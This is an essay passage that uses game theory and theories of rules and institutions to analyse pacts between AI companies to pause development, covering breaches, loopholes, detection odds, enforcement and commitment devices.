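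In their notation, Γ is the full game and Γ′ is the restricted game. Bᵢⱼ(Γ′) is the set of branches that the restriction takes away from player i at point j. Player i breaks the rules of Γ′ at j by choosing any branch in Bᵢⱼ(Γ′).

A *rule* is then a statement of what a player may, must or must not do at some point in the game. The player may make any move the restriction leaves, must make the move if only one is left, and must not make any move the restriction removes. For Muthoo and Shepsle, the rules also include who moves, when they move and what they know at the time, so a player can break the rules by acting out of turn as well as by doing something forbidden.

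Suppose that Alpha and Beta each have three moves in the full game. They can pause, build openly or build secretly. A company that pauses will start building as soon as it sees the other doing so. Open building therefore gains no head start, but secret building does. With the payoffs from the first Alpha and Beta table, the full game looks like this:

| | Beta pauses | Beta builds openly | Beta builds secretly |
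|---|---|---|---|
| **Alpha pauses** | 6, 6 | 5, 5 | 3, 7 |
| **Alpha builds openly** | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| **Alpha builds secretly** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

Now the companies sign a pact that allows only pausing. The restricted game has a single cell, in which both get 6. In the full game, Alpha can get 7 by building secretly while Beta pauses, so mutual pausing isn't a Nash equilibrium. Someone who analysed only the restricted game would miss this and conclude that the pact can't fail, because neither company has another move there.

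The same move can break one pact and comply with another. For example, building openly would break the pause pact but comply with a transparency pact that removed only secret building. The transparency pact might be enough to produce a pause. If both companies keep to it, pausing is never worse than building openly, and it is better (6 against 5) when the other company pauses too. A restriction can leave each company any one, any two or all three of its moves, which makes seven possible sets of moves per company and 49 restricted games for the pair.

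A rule in this sense leaves the forbidden move physically possible, while some other constraints make it impossible. DeLeon (2013), in *Rules in Computer Games Compared to Rules in Traditional Games*, likens the rules of computer games to laws of physics and those of other games to laws of society. A chip that could not run a large training job without a licence would work like a rule in a computer game, because it would remove secret building from the full game as well as the restricted one. If someone found a way to alter the chip, doing so would be a new branch of the full game, and the pact would need a rule against it.

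### Following, revising and breaking

Players usually adopt rules before they know the circumstances in which the rules will apply. Muthoo and Shepsle write that once players know the circumstances, each can follow or break the rules, or they can revise the rules together by a procedure the rules provide.

Suppose Alpha and Beta sign their pact in January, and it allows them to change its terms by a joint vote. In June, a company outside the pact overtakes them both. Alpha and Beta can continue the pause, vote to suspend it for three months, or vote to end it for good. Alpha can also start building without a vote. Only this last option is a breach, because Alpha skipped the vote, even if its engineers would have done exactly the same work on the same day after one.

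An unforeseen event is not a breach either. Contracts often set out how the parties will renegotiate if something unexpected happens, and renegotiating is then a move in the restricted game. Players also break no rules when they act where none exist. Muthoo and Shepsle distinguish their subject from the economist Avinash Dixit's work on lawlessness, which examines how people govern their dealings when official institutions are missing or weak. Before Alpha and Beta sign anything, no pact has removed any branches, so building in secret breaks no agreement between them.

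### Whose restricted game is in force?

The definition works only once someone has settled which restricted game applies. According to Muthoo and Shepsle, a restricted game may emerge by itself, or people may choose or impose it. It lasts until some group is both willing and able to replace it. In a parliament, that group may be a majority, but two companies with no authority above them have no majority. If Alpha announces that the pact is over and starts building, Alpha can call this a withdrawal and Beta can call it a breach. Both descriptions are defensible unless the pact has an exit clause that settles the matter, for instance by requiring six months' notice.

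The written rules may also differ from the ones that people expect each other to keep. Drivers do 65 miles an hour in a 55 zone, and Europe's monetary union admitted countries that had only come close to meeting its limits on debt and deficits. Stenros and Montola (2024), in *The Rule Book*, cite the folklorist Kenneth Goldstein, who noticed that people told him the rules they should follow when playing games, not the ones they did follow.

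An AI pact could drift in the same way. If it capped training runs and every company went 5% over the cap and nobody objected, they would all be breaking the rules as written but not as practiced. The practice is the better guide to what a company will do when a rival goes 5% over, but a court or an arbitrator would probably start from the text. The definition gives no reason to prefer the text or the practice.

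In a second model that Muthoo and Shepsle sketch, the members of an organisation begin each period by keeping or changing its rules through the accepted procedure. Any member may then try to break the rules, and if the attempt succeeds, different rules govern the rest of the period. The model fits an open breach that others accept, as when a speaker of parliament ends a debate without authority and a majority backs him. It doesn't fit secret building, because Alpha gets its payoff of 7 only if Beta keeps following the old rules.

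If Alpha builds openly, the definition doesn't settle whether Beta also breaks the pact by building in response. The payoff for open building was 5 because the other company would respond this way. Removing Alpha's branch also removed everything that could follow it, so the restricted game contains no rule about Beta's reply. Taken literally, the definition would make either every reply a breach or none. Real agreements often state what the injured party may do. To include such a clause, a modeller would have to keep the forbidden branch in the tree and mark it as forbidden.

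### Moves that the others never considered

If Beta mistakes the restricted game for the whole game, its entire strategy is to pause, and it has no plan for what to do if it discovers Alpha's hidden data centre. Muthoo and Shepsle call such an event a black swan. The other players planned assuming that everyone would follow the rules, so they have to choose again in a game that is new to them. At first only the rule breaker has thought about the new game, and it may have misjudged what the others will do.

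This also matters for Alpha's decision. Rubinstein argues that a strategy in equilibrium includes both a plan of action and the considerations that make that plan the best one. Beta's likely response to a secret project is one of the considerations that could keep Alpha pausing. If Beta has never thought about a secret project, it has no planned response, so Alpha has to guess what Beta would do.

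Games with unawareness are one formal answer to this problem. Such a model contains the full game and the game as each player sees it, including how each player thinks the others see it. Each player chooses the best move in its own version of the game.

In the example, Beta might see only a choice between pausing and building openly. Pausing is then at least as good whatever Alpha does, so Beta pauses. If Alpha knows that Beta has overlooked secret building, Alpha builds secretly and gets 7. The result is worse if both companies think of building secretly but each wrongly believes that the other hasn't. Each then builds secretly, expecting the other to pause and hoping to get 7, and both get 5.

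Never having thought of a move is different from being sure it won't happen. A company that has considered secret building and dismissed it can still plan for it, just as people insure against disasters they don't expect. Muthoo and Shepsle treat the two cases alike, which makes the difficulty look larger than it is for an AI pact. People have already thought of secret building, since so much of the discussion in AI treaty proposals is about detecting it.

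Moves that no negotiator has thought of are harder to deal with. A game with unawareness doesn't reveal them, because the modeller has to write down the full game before deciding which parts a player overlooks. The modeller must also make an assumption about how Beta will interpret a data centre that isn't in Beta's version of the game. Beta might work out what Alpha has done, or mistake the building for something harmless.

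In *Breaking the rules*, Hedges quotes the economist David Kreps, who complained that game theory needs "clear and distinct" rules and can't analyse free-form competition, which makes it extremely limited as a tool for some important economic problems. Kreps hoped that theorists would adapt it to handle ambiguous rules. Competition between AI companies is a good example of free-form competition, because nobody could list every move open to them.

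Even chess would be hard to describe in full. In *The Rules of the Game*, Suits tells of two retired generals, Ivan and Abdul, who break the rules of every game they play whenever they can get away with it. In their last chess match, Ivan moves his queen illegally and Abdul puts it in his pocket. Ivan later glues Abdul's king to the board, but Abdul has brought a bottle of solvent, and the match ends in a fight. A description of the full game would have to include actions like these, which the short rule book for the restricted game leaves out.

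Muthoo and Shepsle's definition doesn't remove Kreps's difficulty, because it starts from a full game that is already completely specified. It can still be useful for analyzing parts of the AI race where the main options are known, such as the decision whether to exceed a cap on training.

### Loopholes and penalties

Suppose the pact defines building as training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. Alpha trains several smaller models, each just under the limit, and combines them into one as capable as the model the pact was meant to prevent. Alpha has followed the rules if the restricted game is the one in the text, but has broken them if it is the one both companies thought they were agreeing to. Beta will probably respond based on what it thought it had agreed to, so a loophole can end the pact even if both companies have complied with its text.

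Hedges describes a loophole in an earlier attempt to control software, the American export controls on encryption. The controls at the time didn't cover printed books, so a book made up entirely of source code could legally leave the country. Hedges quotes Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, on such a book. Another of Hedges's examples is a contest for obscure computer programs that gave a prize in 1992 for the worst abuse of its rules. The organisers evidently regarded looking for loopholes as part of the game, unlike officials who write export controls, though the text of a rule may look the same in both cases.

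Penalties raise a similar difficulty. Suits (1973) holds in *The Elements of Sport* that a player who breaks one of the rules that make up a game is no longer playing it, but he makes an exception for rules with a fixed penalty. A hockey player can break one of these, accept the penalty and go on playing, which is sometimes good tactics. In the terms used here, the restricted game still includes the foul, along with its penalty.

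If the AI pact fined secret building 0.5, Alpha would still do better by building secretly (6.5 against 6). The payoffs are the same whether Alpha has broken a promise or paid a fee. Beta would care about the difference, because a company that pays a fee is keeping to the agreement, but a company that breaks a promise may break the next one too. The companies can settle this in the pact by stating whether paying the fine restores a company to good standing.

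### The cheat, the trifler and the spoilsport

Suits also distinguished kinds of people who fail to play a game properly. An ordinary player accepts both its rules and its goals, as the magazine article *Cheats might break the rules, but spoilsports throw them away completely* explains. A cheat accepts only the goals, and a spoilsport accepts neither. A trifler accepts the rules but not the goals, like a chess player who makes only legal moves but doesn't care about checkmate.

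Suppose the goal for AI companies is to reach AGI first, and the rules are a pact that limits how they may do it. The cheat secretly builds AI in ways the pact forbids. The trifler obeys the pact but isn't trying to be first, perhaps because its existing models make enough money. The spoilsport might publish its best model for anyone to copy, regardless of the pact, so that no company can gain a lead.

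Muthoo and Shepsle's definition groups the cheat with the spoilsport because both choose forbidden moves, but they can affect the other players quite differently. The historian Johan Huizinga thought that a spoilsport causes the other players more trouble than a cheat does, and the University of Tulsa's *On Being a Poor Sport* suggests that this is because the cheat respects the rules enough to hide his cheating. The payoffs in the example also give the cheat a selfish reason to hide it. Building secretly is worth 7 to Alpha while Beta pauses but only 5 once Beta builds too, so Alpha wants Beta to keep following the pact. A spoilsport has no such interest and may destroy the pact in public.

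In an AI pact, the cheat may be more dangerous than the spoilsport. Beta gets 3 if Alpha builds secretly and 5 if Alpha builds openly, because it can respond at once to an open breach. Huizinga's ranking of the spoilsport as worse suits a card game, where the players mainly want the game to continue. In an AI race, players also have to worry about what a rival gains while the game continues.

Suits's claim that cheats can't really win has critics even in sport. *Why the rules do not prohibit cheating in sports* (MacRae, 2023) attributes its persistence among philosophers mainly to Suits's influence. Suits's own account of rules makes the claim weaker still for AI. In his account, players accept the rules of a game only because the rules make the game possible. A runner stays on the track because cutting across the infield would not be running the race. Countries that refrain from using nuclear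 weapons do so because of what the weapons would cause, and AI companies would likewise pause to avoid a disaster. Their rules limit the pursuit of something that exists apart from the rules. A company that built AGI in breach of a pact would therefore still have AGI, whereas a golfer who cheats gets the trophy without the victory.

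## Do rules guide behaviour, or does the response to breaking them?

A company that has signed a pact to pause might keep it because it has given its word, or only because it expects its rivals to retaliate if it starts building. The two motives look the same from outside, because the company pauses either way. A third view is that pacts change events mainly when somebody breaks them, because a breach can lead to new rules.

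Negotiators would draft a pact differently depending on which of these they believed. If companies tend to keep their word, clear wording and public promises matter most. If companies fear the response to a breach, inspections are a better use of money. And if breaches lead to new rules, the negotiators should plan for what happens after the first breach.

### Rules as constraints

The economist Douglass North gave the best-known statement of the view that rules guide behaviour. *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* (Hindriks and Guala, 2014) takes his account as its starting point. North called institutions the rules of the game in a society and defined them as constraints people devise to shape their dealings with each other. They include constitutions, property law, customs and taboos. In his account, institutions reduce uncertainty because someone who wants to borrow money or bury a relative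 can follow the usual procedure without working out what everyone else might do.

But a rule can be in force without guiding anyone. Hindriks and Guala mention a French law of 1799 that forbade women to wear trousers. Politicians proposed repealing it in 2010, long after anyone had last tried to enforce it. Muthoo and Shepsle argue that any rule is superfluous if obeying it is in people's interest anyway. When it isn't, they think people's reason for obeying must be an expectation that bad things will happen to those who don't.

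In *Institutions and their strength*, Hindriks (2021) interprets North as saying that people obey a rule if and because someone enforces it. North also wrote that people try to win by fair means and sometimes by foul. So his account already relies partly on how others respond when a rule is broken.

The philosopher John Searle gave rules a larger role, arguing that some of them create the activities they govern. He called these constitutive rules and distinguished them from regulative rules, which apply to things people could do anyway. The rule about which side of the road to drive on is regulative, because people could drive before it existed. A constitutive rule has the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, certain pieces of printed paper count as money in the United States, and without some such rule nobody could pay with them.

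An AI pact would probably contain both regulative and constitutive rules. A limit on training runs is regulative, because companies could train models before the pact existed. A clause that makes a letter to the other members count as notice of withdrawal is constitutive, because without it a company could send the letter but could not withdraw by doing so. The withdrawal clause fits awkwardly with Muthoo and Shepsle's definition, in which rules only take moves away. Sending the letter is a move in the full game with or without the clause, and the clause changes how the other companies will interpret it.

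Constitutive rules also limit how much the fear of retaliation can explain. Beta can't punish breaches of the pact unless it can tell a breach from a lawful withdrawal, and that difference exists only because of the rules.

### Rules as names for what already pays

A rival tradition starts from behaviour. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis analysed conventions, such as driving on the right, as solutions to games with several equilibria. He called a regularity a convention if people conform to it, expect others to conform, and prefer to conform as long as others do, and if all of this is common knowledge. American drivers would have good reason to keep right even if no law required it, because everyone else does.

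The economist Andrew Schotter extended the idea to institutions in general, describing them as regularities in behaviour that are equilibria of a game. The political scientist Randall Calvert took a similar view. *The Rules of the Game: What Rules? Which Game?* (Shepsle, 2016) explains that, for Calvert, an institution exists only if nearly everyone does best by following it nearly all the time, given that nearly everyone else follows it too. On this view, a rule describes a pattern of behaviour that people already have reason to follow.

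This explains why official and real rules can differ. In many American states the speed limit is 65 miles an hour, but many cars go up to 75. Hindriks and Guala suggest that the police might ignore cars at 65 to 70, fine some near 75, and fine all above it. Drivers then have a reason to stay below 75 but little reason to stay below 65, and the police don't waste effort stopping everyone who is slightly over the limit.

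The same reasoning applies to a pact with the following payoffs. Alpha gets 6 if both companies pause. If it builds in secret and Beta doesn't find out, it gets 10. If Beta finds out and responds, Alpha gets 2. Let q be the chance of detection. Secret building is then worth

10 × (1 − q) + 2 × q = 10 − 8q

Alpha's expected payoff from building is less than 6 only if the chance of detection, q, is more than one half. If q is 25%, Alpha expects 8 from building and breaks the pact, but if q is 75%, it expects 4 and keeps to the pact.

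The calculation doesn't include the pact. Alpha would do the same without it if Beta responded to secret building in the same way. But Beta's response may depend on the pact. Without it, Beta might not be looking for a secret project, or might not see one as a reason to retaliate.

Detection also deters Alpha only if Beta is likely to act on it. Suppose Beta would detect 60% of secret projects but respond to only 80% of those it detected, and Alpha would still get 10 if Beta did nothing. Alpha then faces a 48% chance of a response, and building is worth 6.16, slightly more than pausing. Alpha acts on its own estimate of that chance, so an inspection system that would catch 90% of secret projects won't deter Alpha if Alpha thinks it would catch only 40%.

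### Why an absence of breaches proves little

Nobody has ever robbed the gold vault at Fort Knox, partly because thieves expect the guards to stop them. The lack of robberies therefore doesn't show that the guards are unnecessary. Their response to a robbery is off the path of play, meaning that it never happens, but the expectation of it still affects behaviour.

Inspectors of an AI pact could be in the same position. If the chance of detection is 90%, building in secret is worth only 2.8, so nobody builds and the inspectors find nothing year after year. If the members then dismiss the inspectors to save money and detection becomes impossible, building in secret is worth 10.

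A clean record doesn't prove that the inspectors are necessary either. Suppose the companies are so afraid of the technology that even building it undetected is worth only 5 to them. They would pause without any inspectors, and the record would be just as clean.

One way to tell the two cases apart is to change the enforcement and see whether behaviour changes. The economists Vikram Maheshri and Giovanni Mastrobuoni did something like this with Italian bank robberies, in a study whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *When defense is not a public good* (2020). They used data on when banks hired and dismissed security guards over a decade. A guard made a bank 35% to 40% less likely to be robbed. The law against robbery was the same for guarded and unguarded banks, so the law alone can't explain the difference.

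More than half of that reduction came from robbers moving to unguarded banks nearby. So for every 100 robberies a bank would suffer without a guard, a guard would prevent 35 to 40 at that bank but fewer than 20 overall. Similarly, if an AI pact inspected only the largest data centres, those sites could have clean records while secret projects ran elsewhere.

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that people usually follow custom without calculating, and that self-interest takes control only when custom goes too far against their interests. They then reflect and find selfish reasons to carry on, such as the disapproval they would face if they stopped. Hindriks (2021), in *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control*, describes Pettit's comparison of self-interest to posts on either side of a ball rolling in a straight line. The posts do nothing unless the ball veers, and then they keep it on course.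 Alpha's engineers might likewise keep to the pact out of habit, and think about the inspectors only when a breakthrough made building tempting.

Hindriks objects that self-interest often motivates people from the start. Pettit's examples include slaveholders, who supposedly kept slaves out of custom and thought about the economic benefits only when critics challenged them. Hindriks replies that slaves were a source of cheap labour all along. He adds that someone may decide not to cheat partly because it is wrong and partly because they might get caught, when neither reason would have been enough alone. His criticism seems right for AI companies, which would hardly sign a pact without first working out what they would have to give up.

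### Rules that select an equilibrium

Hindriks and Guala argue that theories of rules and theories of equilibria each leave out something the other supplies. Their main example is a game in which two people can each use a piece of land or leave it alone.

| | Second person uses it | Second person leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| **First person uses it** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **First person leaves it** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

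This is a game of chicken, with two equilibria in which one person uses the land and the other stays away. If they have no way to decide who stays away, in the best symmetric equilibrium they each choose at random and get an average of 1. If they follow the rule that whoever arrives first uses the land, and each is equally likely to arrive first, the average rises to 1.5. Nobody needs to punish offenders, because a latecomer who uses the land anyway gets 0 instead of 1.

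Some butterflies behave the same way. When a male enters a patch of sunlight that another male occupies, the two fight briefly and the newcomer nearly always leaves. Butterflies can't switch to another arrangement, but people can put their rule into words and so can consider replacing it, for instance with a lottery. Hindriks and Guala conclude that institutions are *rules in equilibrium*. The rule describes a pattern that nobody gains by leaving, and it also helps people settle on that pattern instead of another.

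Rules can therefore affect behaviour even among players who care only about themselves. In a stag hunt, a pact without penalties could lead both companies to hold back rather than race, because each would expect the other to hold back. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the same pact would not change behaviour, because each company does better by racing whatever the other does. With the payoffs of 6, 10 and 2, a written rule can help the companies to pause together only if detection is more likely than not.

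Hindriks and Guala also argue that constitutive rules are regulative rules with a new word added. For example, a regulative rule might let only the first person to occupy a piece of land use it. It can be rewritten as two rules: whoever occupies land first owns it, and whoever owns land has the exclusive right to use it. The word "owns" conveniently links the condition to the consequence, but people would behave the same way without it.

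Searle replied that this argument assumes what it is supposed to explain. The strategies in the land game are instructions to use the land or stay off it, but an owner has a right to use land, not an instruction to use it. In his view, rights and obligations give people reasons to act that don't depend on what they want. He drives on the right only because everyone else does, but he would still have an obligation to keep his promises if most people broke theirs.

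Searle is right that telling someone to keep off the land doesn't mean the same as saying who has a right to it. The difference would matter for a pact if obligations also change what people do. If the chance of detection fell to 10%, a company that paused only out of obligation would keep pausing, while one that paused only out of fear of being caught would start building.

In *On defining institutions*, the economist Geoffrey Hodgson (2015) accepts much of Hindriks and Guala's account of how institutions work, but rejects their definition. He argues that a definition should identify what a thing is, and that an equilibrium is only an outcome. If birds were defined by flying, a bird would stop being one whenever it sat on a branch. Hodgson therefore defines institutions as systems of rules, whether or not behaviour has settled into an equilibrium.

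By this definition, an AI pact would still exist in the week after a breach, while its members were deciding what to do. That matches how people talk about treaties. Hodgson also requires that a rule constrain people in practice, even if nobody ever breaks it. This requirement excludes the French law on trousers. But calling the pact a system of rules doesn't explain why its members obey it. Hodgson thinks people often obey rules partly out of duty and habit, as well as self-interest.

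### Rules that people feel but break

The theory of rules in equilibrium does not easily explain rules that many people break. Hindriks later developed a broader theory, in which a rule can govern behaviour even if most people break it. A social norm exists, he argues, if a substantial number of people expect others to believe that everyone ought to act in a certain way. It governs behaviour if it makes people more inclined to comply. For example, drivers who exceed the speed limit might drive even faster if there were no limit.

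People don't have to agree with a norm for it to exist. Hindriks imagines a dictatorship in which everyone must express loyalty whenever an official is present. All the citizens secretly condemn the rule, but each assumes the others believe in it. Similarly, each AI company might privately think a pact pointless while assuming its rivals take it seriously.

Hindriks measures the strength of a norm as the amount by which the norm and the expected penalties together reduce the attraction of breaking it, divided by the reduction needed to make compliance worthwhile. In his example, cheating in an exam is worth 20 to students and honesty is worth 10, so the reduction needed is 10. At one university, the expected penalties contribute 4 and the honour code itself adds 2, so the norm's strength is 0.6 and cheating is widespread. At another, the penalties are the same but students care more about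 the code, which adds 8. The norm's strength is 1.2, and students are honest.

The same method works for the AI pact. Undetected building is worth 4 more to Alpha than pausing, so the pact needs a weight of 4. Detection lowers Alpha's payoff by 8, so the expected penalty has a weight of 8q, where q is the chance of detection. If q is 30%, that weight is 2.4, which isn't enough. But if Alpha also attaches a weight of 2 to keeping its word, the total is 4.4 and it pauses. With that added weight, Alpha needs only a 25% chance of detection to keep its promise, instead of 50%.

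Searle would object to treating an obligation as one more item in the calculation, where a large enough prize always outweighs a promise. Hindriks's theory does allow for people he calls saints, who always follow norms, as well as villains, who respond only to penalties, and sinners, who feel bound by the norm but sometimes give in to temptation. A company probably contains all three, so how much weight it gives a promise may depend on who is making the decision.

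People's reasons for obeying a norm can also change over time. Singapore banned chewing gum in 1992, after vandals had stuck it on the door sensors of trains, and imposed heavy fines. Hindriks reports that Singaporeans have since come to take pride in their clean city, and that more of them now remind family members not to litter. He treats this as a typical case in which people obey at first because of penalties and later because they accept the norm. But the fines remain and gum is no longer on sale, so clean streets alone can't show how much pride affects people's behaviour.

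### When a breach changes the rules

In 1881, Irish members of the British House of Commons were holding up its business with long speeches. The Speaker, Sir Henry Brand, told the prime minister that he would end the debate the next morning and call a vote, although the rules gave him no power to do so. He went ahead, and a majority supported him. The Commons then changed its standing orders to give the Speaker that power.

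Speaker Thomas Brackett Reed did something similar in the US House of Representatives in 1890. The House could act only if more than half of its members took part. Reed's Republicans had a slim majority and couldn't always reach that number alone, so the Democrats could block business by demanding a roll call and then refusing to answer to their names. On 30 January, 161 members voted yes, 2 voted no, and 165 were in the room but didn't vote. Reed had the doors locked and told the clerk to count the silent members as present. According to Shepsle, when one of them protested, Reed asked whether he was denying that he was present. The House wrote Reed's practice into its rules on 14 February.

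In both cases the breach came before the rule that permitted it. Neither the old rule nor fear of punishment prevented the breach. But the expected response mattered, because Brand and Reed needed majority support, and a speaker who expected the chamber to overrule him would have had much less reason to break the rule.

Muthoo and Shepsle suggest that some people take such risks because they do badly under the existing rules, and others because the rules no longer work and are too hard to change. Robert Byrd, the majority leader of the US Senate, had the second problem in 1977, when two senators held up a bill for thirteen days with hundreds of amendments. Changing the rules to stop this would have required two thirds of the senators to end debate, and the two could then have used the same tactic against the change. Byrd instead arranged for the vice president, who was presiding, to reject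 the amendments in a way that Shepsle thinks the rules didn't allow. The Senate formally changed the rule in 1979.

Muthoo and Shepsle warn that breaking a rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for reforming it. Many constitutional amendments pass without any earlier violation. Some rules also survive regular violations, such as the rule for settling differences between the two chambers of Congress. If one chamber votes 10 million dollars for a subsidy and the other votes 12 million, the negotiators have to settle on a figure between the two. Shepsle reports that negotiators sometimes go outside such limits. Members rarely object, because a successful objection could sink the whole bill.

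Shepsle gives another reason why members may tolerate a breach without rewriting the rule. A new rule will apply to every future dispute, and nobody knows who will benefit from it. If one member of an AI pact slightly exceeded a training limit, the members could likewise decide that reopening the text might be worse for them than letting the breach pass.

### Breach with apology

In some games, breaking a rule is part of the equilibrium. Muthoo and Shepsle describe Calvert's 1993 model, in which two players face a prisoner's dilemma in every round. Cooperation is a heavier burden in some rounds than in others, and each player knows only its own burden. Insisting on cooperation when the burden is very heavy would be wasteful. But if players could excuse themselves just by claiming a heavy burden, they would do so all the time.

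In Calvert's solution, a player that defects must apologise by cooperating for a fixed number of rounds while the other player defects. After that, both cooperate again. Calvert shows that under some conditions neither player can gain by departing from this arrangement.

The original Alpha and Beta payoffs (6 each for mutual restraint, 5 each for mutual haste, and 7 against 3 if one presses ahead alone) show how this can work. Suppose an emergency reduces Alpha's payoff from holding back by k in one round, and each round's payoffs are worth 90% of the previous round's. By pressing ahead, Alpha gets 7 instead of 6 − k, a gain of 1 + k. If it must then apologise for one round, it gets 3 instead of 6, a loss worth 2.7 in the current round. Alpha therefore breaks the rule only if k is more than 1.7. A two-round apology would raise the threshold to about 4.1.

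Alpha also has to be willing to apologise. If refusing would end cooperation for good, Alpha would save 2 in the first round, by getting 5 instead of 3, and lose 1 in every later round. Those later losses are worth 9 today, so it apologises. (This ignores the chance of further emergencies.)

If Alpha pressed ahead, the pact would still be working as intended, though an observer might think that it had failed or that its rules were about to change. The breach would change only who held back in the next round. For AI companies, an apology could be a period in which the offender paused while its rivals caught up. But this works only if Beta can see the breach and the breach doesn't win the race, because a company that has already built AGI has little reason to apologise.

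### What evidence would tell the explanations apart?

If companies keep to a pact because they fear the response to breaking it, they are likely to start building when they learn that inspections have ended, even though the rule remains. If the rule itself guides them, they are likely to keep pausing. The reverse test would be to let the pact expire while rivals stay just as ready to retaliate. Companies guided by fear would then keep pausing, while those guided by the rule would feel free to build.

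Nobody has run such tests on AI companies, but economists have run similar ones on individuals. Hakimov and Kajackaite (2024), in *Breaking bad*, had people play many rounds of an online game in which they could gain by lying. They asked some players to be honest and promised them that nobody would check. These players rarely cheated, and players whose reports were checked rarely did either. A third group didn't know whether there would be checks, and members who went several rounds without a check began to cheat more.

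Fear of detection can't easily explain why people were honest when they had been promised that nobody would check. Most of them seem to have needed only a request to be honest. But the possibility of checks made honesty depend on whether the checks took place. For a pact, this suggests that announcing inspections and then not carrying them out could be worse than relying on promises.

Enforcement may also weaken the motives that make people follow rules without it. In *Fraud Deterrence Institutions Reduce Intrinsic Honesty*, Galeotti, Maggian and Villeval (2020) gave public transport passengers with and without valid tickets a chance to keep money that wasn't theirs. Some had just met ticket inspectors, and the fare dodgers among them behaved less honestly than fare dodgers who hadn't.

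If something similar happened in an AI pact, more inspection could reduce compliance. Suppose raising the chance of detection from 30% to 40% cut the weight Alpha attached to its word from 2 to 0.5. The pact's total weight would fall from 4.4 to 3.7, below the 4 it needs, and Alpha would start building. These figures are invented, and companies may not react as passengers do. But the example shows why the effects of promises and inspections can't simply be added together.

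It is harder to test whether breaches cause rules to change, because the same pressure can produce both. Obstruction gave Brand a reason to break the rules and the majority a reason to rewrite them. He and the prime minister had agreed that the government would revise the rules after his breach, so the breach was one step in a planned reform.

A fair test would compare similar crises with and without a breach. The US Senate went through one without a breach in 1917, when a few senators caused a public outcry by blocking a proposal to arm merchant ships. The Senate then agreed to create a procedure for ending debate, without anyone breaking the rules first. Historians could look for more crises to compare, but they would also have to count the breaches that led to nothing, which are much easier to overlook than Reed locking the doors.

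## Can players change the game they are in?

Brand and Reed changed the rules of their chambers because they did badly under them. In most models of the AI race, the players cannot change the rules. Hedges quotes Abba Schwartz's complaint about such models. Schwartz wondered why players who are supposed to be so smart are "playing this silly game" when they could change the rules and do better.

Two companies in a prisoner's dilemma might get out of it by changing their moves or payoffs. For example, each could leave a deposit that it loses if it presses ahead. They might also keep the same moves and payoffs but see their situation differently, perhaps as a problem to solve together. Game theorists agree that deposits can work, but disagree about whether seeing the game differently can.

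In most of the examples that follow, Alpha and Beta make one choice each, with these payoffs:

| | Beta holds back | Beta presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Alpha presses ahead** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

### Tying one's own hands

Suppose each company deposits 3 with a bank, which gives the money to charity if the company presses ahead. If the rival holds back, pressing ahead now yields 2 instead of 5, less than the 3 from holding back. If the rival presses ahead, doing the same yields −2 instead of 1, less than the 0 from holding back. Holding back is therefore now the dominant strategy. Any deposit above 2 would have this effect, and if both companies hold back, both get their money back.

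The deposit is a *commitment*, a step by which a player binds its own later choice in a way others can see and rely on. *An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), shows how a player can gain by giving up some freedom in this way. In one example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which the buyer forfeits $5,000 by paying more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

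A threat, for Schelling, is a commitment to do something that one would rather not do. Alpha's announcement that it will press ahead if Beta does is not a threat in this sense, because Alpha would then want to press ahead anyway, to get 1 instead of 0. Alpha could instead threaten to give its best model away to everyone if Beta presses ahead. That would hurt Alpha too, so Beta has no reason to believe it unless Alpha has made it hard for itself to back down. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, lists three ways to make threats and promises believable: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's own future payoffs, and manipulating risk. He also argues that a threat can be credible without hurting the other side more than the side that makes it, contrary to a common view.

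A promise commits a player to the other party. Schelling points out that corporations benefit from their legal "right" to be sued, because nobody would lend money to a company that couldn't be sued for repayment. He also imagines a kidnapper who would like to release his victim, and a victim who would promise not to inform on him. They can't make the deal because the victim has no way to commit himself to keeping that promise.

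In the prisoner's dilemma, one binding promise can be enough to get both players to hold back. Suppose Alpha promises to copy Beta's move, and Beta moves first. Beta can get 3 by holding back or 1 by pressing ahead, so it holds back, and Alpha does the same. Alpha's promise has to be binding because Alpha could get 5 by breaking it once Beta has held back. As Schelling shows with a similar game, a single promise works only if the other player goes first. If both move at the same time, both must be able to make binding promises.

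The companies still have to decide whether to leave their deposits. If Alpha leaves one and Beta doesn't, Alpha will hold back and Beta will press ahead, so Alpha gets 0 and Beta gets 5. If neither leaves one, they get 1 each, and if both do, they get 3 each. These are the payoffs of the original dilemma. Each company does better by not leaving a deposit, whatever the other does, so they face the same dilemma as before, only earlier.

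They can solve it by making each deposit conditional on the other. If Beta refuses, Alpha gets its money back at once and is no worse off. If Beta agrees, Alpha gets 3 instead of 1. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes legal contracts in this way, since each party commits only if the other does. Its other example is a shop's promise to match any competitor's price. When every seller makes this promise, charging the monopoly price becomes a dominant strategy for each of them, which helps the sellers and hurts their customers.

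Rivals can also commit themselves to racing. Schelling describes a driver who speeds up until he can't stop, which forces the other driver to give way. A company that borrowed heavily to build data centres might likewise be unable to afford a pause. This could persuade its rival to hold back in a game of chicken, but in a stag hunt it would only remove the outcome that both prefer. Even in chicken, the drivers will crash if both commit themselves before either notices what the other has done.

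### What if there is no court?

A deposit needs someone trustworthy to hold it. Even in Schelling's example, the seller could pay the third party to release the buyer from the bet. Spreading the bet among many people would make this harder. Rival states would have more trouble finding a trustworthy holder, because no bank or court is clearly out of their reach. Schelling called it a remarkable fact that neither people nor nations have a simple, universal way to bind themselves.

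States can sometimes change the game by changing what is physically possible. Schelling suggests that if two countries want to keep an island out of military use, they may have to make it useless. Two countries that wanted to limit AI training could destroy some of their chips, or make chips that can't run large jobs without a licence. A government that changed its mind would then need time to rebuild, and its rival might notice.

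Schelling also suggests dividing a large promise into small ones. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives first risks being cheated out of a million dollars. If they take turns giving a little at a time, neither risks more than one instalment, and both can see that cheating would end the arrangement. Two AI companies could similarly pause for a month at a time instead of committing to a two-year pause.

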